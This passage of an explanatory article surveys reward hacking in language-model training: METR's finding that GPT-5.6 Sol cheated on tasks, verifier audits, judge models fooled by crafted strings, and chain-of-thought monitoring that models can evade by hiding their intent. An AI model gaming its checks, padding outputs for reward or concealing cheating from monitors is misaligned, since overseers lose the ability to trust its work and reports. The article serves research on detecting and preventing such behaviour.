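METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its usual method counts cheating as failure, which gives the lowest figure, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for work the model did not do. OpenAI's other benchmark results led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest estimate is the least plausible.

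Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also exploit checks. Gupta and Joshi audited 13 frontier models on tool-use tasks with scripted graders and found exploit rates from 0% to 22.3%. Such evaluations show that capable models find faults in checks, but not which training reward, if any, taught them to look for those faults.

### Why a program may still be the safer scorer

None of this makes a learned scorer the better choice. A judge model may respond to a confident tone or a familiar opening, while a program that compares two numbers ignores both. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. When another team trained a policy on a judge's yes/no verdicts, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into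 empty outputs that the judge accepted.

A program's faults are also easier to repair than a judge model's, because the program gives the same output the same wrong verdict every time. This consistency lets a policy learn the fault, but it also lets a developer reproduce it, correct the code and keep the case as a permanent test. One audit found a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which a developer can fix and verify in minutes. Stopping a judge model from favoring certain phrases usually means retraining it, which may introduce new weaknesses.

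Gupta and Joshi conclude that developers are right to choose rule-based rewards because they resist hacking. That argument is stronger when the program tests the task itself, as an answer checker does when only the number matters, than when it tests a side effect. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule behind labelled examples, but the checker tested only the labels that the answer produced. One model trained with reinforcement learning listed the labels one by one, without any rule, on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. This checker and the verifier that read two digits both worked as written, and the error was in what their designers had left out.

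### Auditing and repairing the check

A developer can look for such gaps before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested whether auditing the verifier alone predicts what will go wrong. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, by naming the deciding features, such as the user's role. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features those were.

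They then trained the model on checks that were easier to compute. One tested only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. The model began to pad its explanations, and one late example cited eight features where three were enough. The check's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score had raised the true score to 0.871.

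The audit tested checks on prepared explanations of known quality. It measured each check's selection error, which is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The check that encouraged padding had a selection error of 0.208, and its scores were too high on average. Random noise in reading the named features could raise selection error to as much as 0.308, but it only weakened the training signal and did not teach the model to pad its explanations.

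The direction of the error therefore matters as well as its frequency. The two measurements, together with a short trial of how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The padding check did harm in all ten repeat comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the amount of harm varied.

Developers often rely on hidden tests during training, but a model can still learn from its rewards what the tests accept. Egashira and colleagues' models learned to produce the keyword their verifier accepted without being told what it was. A hidden test is more useful if it never contributes to the reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring outputs a second time with a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. A policy passes both scorings if it has really improved, but fails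 the second if it has learned only to satisfy its training verifier.

In Gupta and Joshi's review, comparing training reward with accuracy on held-out tests exposed weak tests in a set of short Python problems. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points without changing held-out accuracy. A panel of judge models gives less protection than its size suggests, because judges share many errors. One study found that nine frontier judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

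Repairing a check usually helps once a developer knows where it is weak. In the Python study, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded outputs. In an evaluation of tool-using agents, stricter graders cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the rate of real success.

Repairs to a judge are less durable. One team found strings that made its judge accept wrong answers, and retrained the judge on them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false acceptances during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses on two datasets recurred. But a new search still found strings that made the retrained judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers.

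A verifier far more accurate than math-verify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Fixing a flaw in the verifier that the policy can exploit helps more than raising its overall accuracy.

Developers can use an exact check occasionally when running it on every output is impractical. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty verifiers with the exact one. When they used the exact verifier once every ten steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact verifier every second step.

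In most cases the models kept producing the keyword but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so all of the training signal came from the exact verifier. The audits by Moya and colleagues needed fewer labels, probably because their correction directly counteracts the hacks it finds, but the two tasks are too different for a firm comparison.

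### Penalties, instructions and monitoring

A KL penalty needs no extra labels, but it doesn't separate hacks from correct answers. The ideal policy from the first section multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, so hacks and correct outputs keep the ratio they had at the start. In the digit task, that ratio was 39.1 hacks to 30.5 correct outputs, so correct outputs could rise to at most about 44%, however small β became. This would be much better than the 2.2% GRPO reached without a penalty, but much worse than the results with audits.

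The penalty is most useful when the starting model rarely hacks, because hacks then stay rare relative to correct outputs. The penalty also limits changes the developer wants, as Yoon and colleagues found when they trained models to follow rules.

Developers can also change the training instructions, for example by forbidding known shortcuts. METR believes that the exact wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats, but that judgement is about evaluation, not training. A new instruction doesn't change the training reward. If it makes hacks rarer at the start, the model has fewer of them to learn from. If the model hacks anyway and the verifier accepts the result, the update still makes the hack more likely.

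Monitoring adds information that the reward lacks if the monitor understands the task, but results so far are mixed. In Gupta and Joshi's review, a language model that compared ten attempts by coding agents at once detected hacks better than one that judged attempts individually, with an F1 score of 0.63 versus 0.45. It still missed most hacks that involved the meaning of the code. Another team measured a pattern in the network's internal activations that accompanied hacking, and reduced the advantage assigned to outputs that showed it strongly. This lowered one small model's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

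A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, since it may include a stated intention to get around a test. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined this use of the chain of thought in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The obfuscation in the title can arise during training. If a grader penalises suspicious reasoning, a model can earn more reward either by no longer cheating or by continuing to cheat without writing about it. In the second case, a monitor that reads the reasoning loses the evidence it relied on to detect the cheating.

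For this reason, OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, according to METR, which says the aim is to reduce the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models, and it investigated whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research, an outside safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

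METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough to be caught, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.
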